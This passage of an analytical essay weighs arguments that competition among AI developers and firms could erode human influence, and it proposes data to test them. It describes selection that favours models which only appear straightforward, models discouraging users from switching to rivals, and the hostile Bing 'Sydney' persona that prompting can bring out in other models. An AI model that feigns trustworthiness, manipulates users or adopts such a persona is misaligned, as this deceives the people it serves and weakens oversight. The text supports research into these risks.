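The measurement can also fail. Christiano warns that if people give more influence to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Using a poor test to discard half of the candidates could leave the ones that are best at passing it.

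Societies, like companies, can respond to the spread of AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Jedlička expects protest, political conflict and changes in public attitudes to slow or redirect the spread of AI. The expectation of advanced AI could also cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

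Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance may only move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI companies and share the money with people who have lost their jobs. Those people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Christiano similarly expects that some countries would slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily.

Jedlička is right that these replies assume resistance will be weaker than competition, and none of the four arguments includes a measurement of their relative strength. The GPT-4o rollback is weak evidence that slow changes would also be reversed, especially if the people who would have to reverse them profit from them.

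### What data could test these arguments

To measure selection between releases, a company needs records of both the candidates it rejected and the ones it released. It could test all 16 candidates for traits it didn't train for, such as how often a model discourages users from switching to a rival. The difference between the released model and the average candidate would show how much the choice favoured each trait.

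With a correlation of 0.1 between the trait and the score, the expected difference would reach twice its standard error after about 130 releases. With a correlation of 0.3, about 13 releases would be enough. Researchers could therefore detect fairly strong selection from one company's records, but they would need data from many companies to detect weak selection.

Researchers without access to rejected candidates could give the same tests to successive models from many developers. They would also need to record what each developer was training for, using published guidelines and descriptions of the reward. If the models that gained the most users in one generation shared a trait, and that trait then became more common in rivals' next models than the rivals' training aims could explain, that would be evidence for Hendrycks's argument.

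Shared training data could produce a similar pattern without selection by users. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted an emotional and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists published the conversations, which became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They also report that developers now usually modify their public models to prevent it.

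The Sydney personality passed between companies although none of them wanted it. But a language model can imitate almost any well-known character, so Sydney may persist only because so many people wrote about it. Researchers could compare how easily models slip into Sydney's personality and into that of an equally famous fictional character. They could also train a model without any text about Sydney and see whether the personality still appears.

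For whole institutions, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and how much of major corporate decision-making and popular culture AI produces. These figures would show whether people were losing influence, but not whether competition was the cause. To test that, researchers could compare companies that have access to the same AI but face different amounts of competition. If Critch and Hendrycks are right, companies with many close rivals should drop human checks sooner, and those that keep the checks should lose customers. If companies that keep them grow just as fast, managers must be dropping the checks for some other reason.
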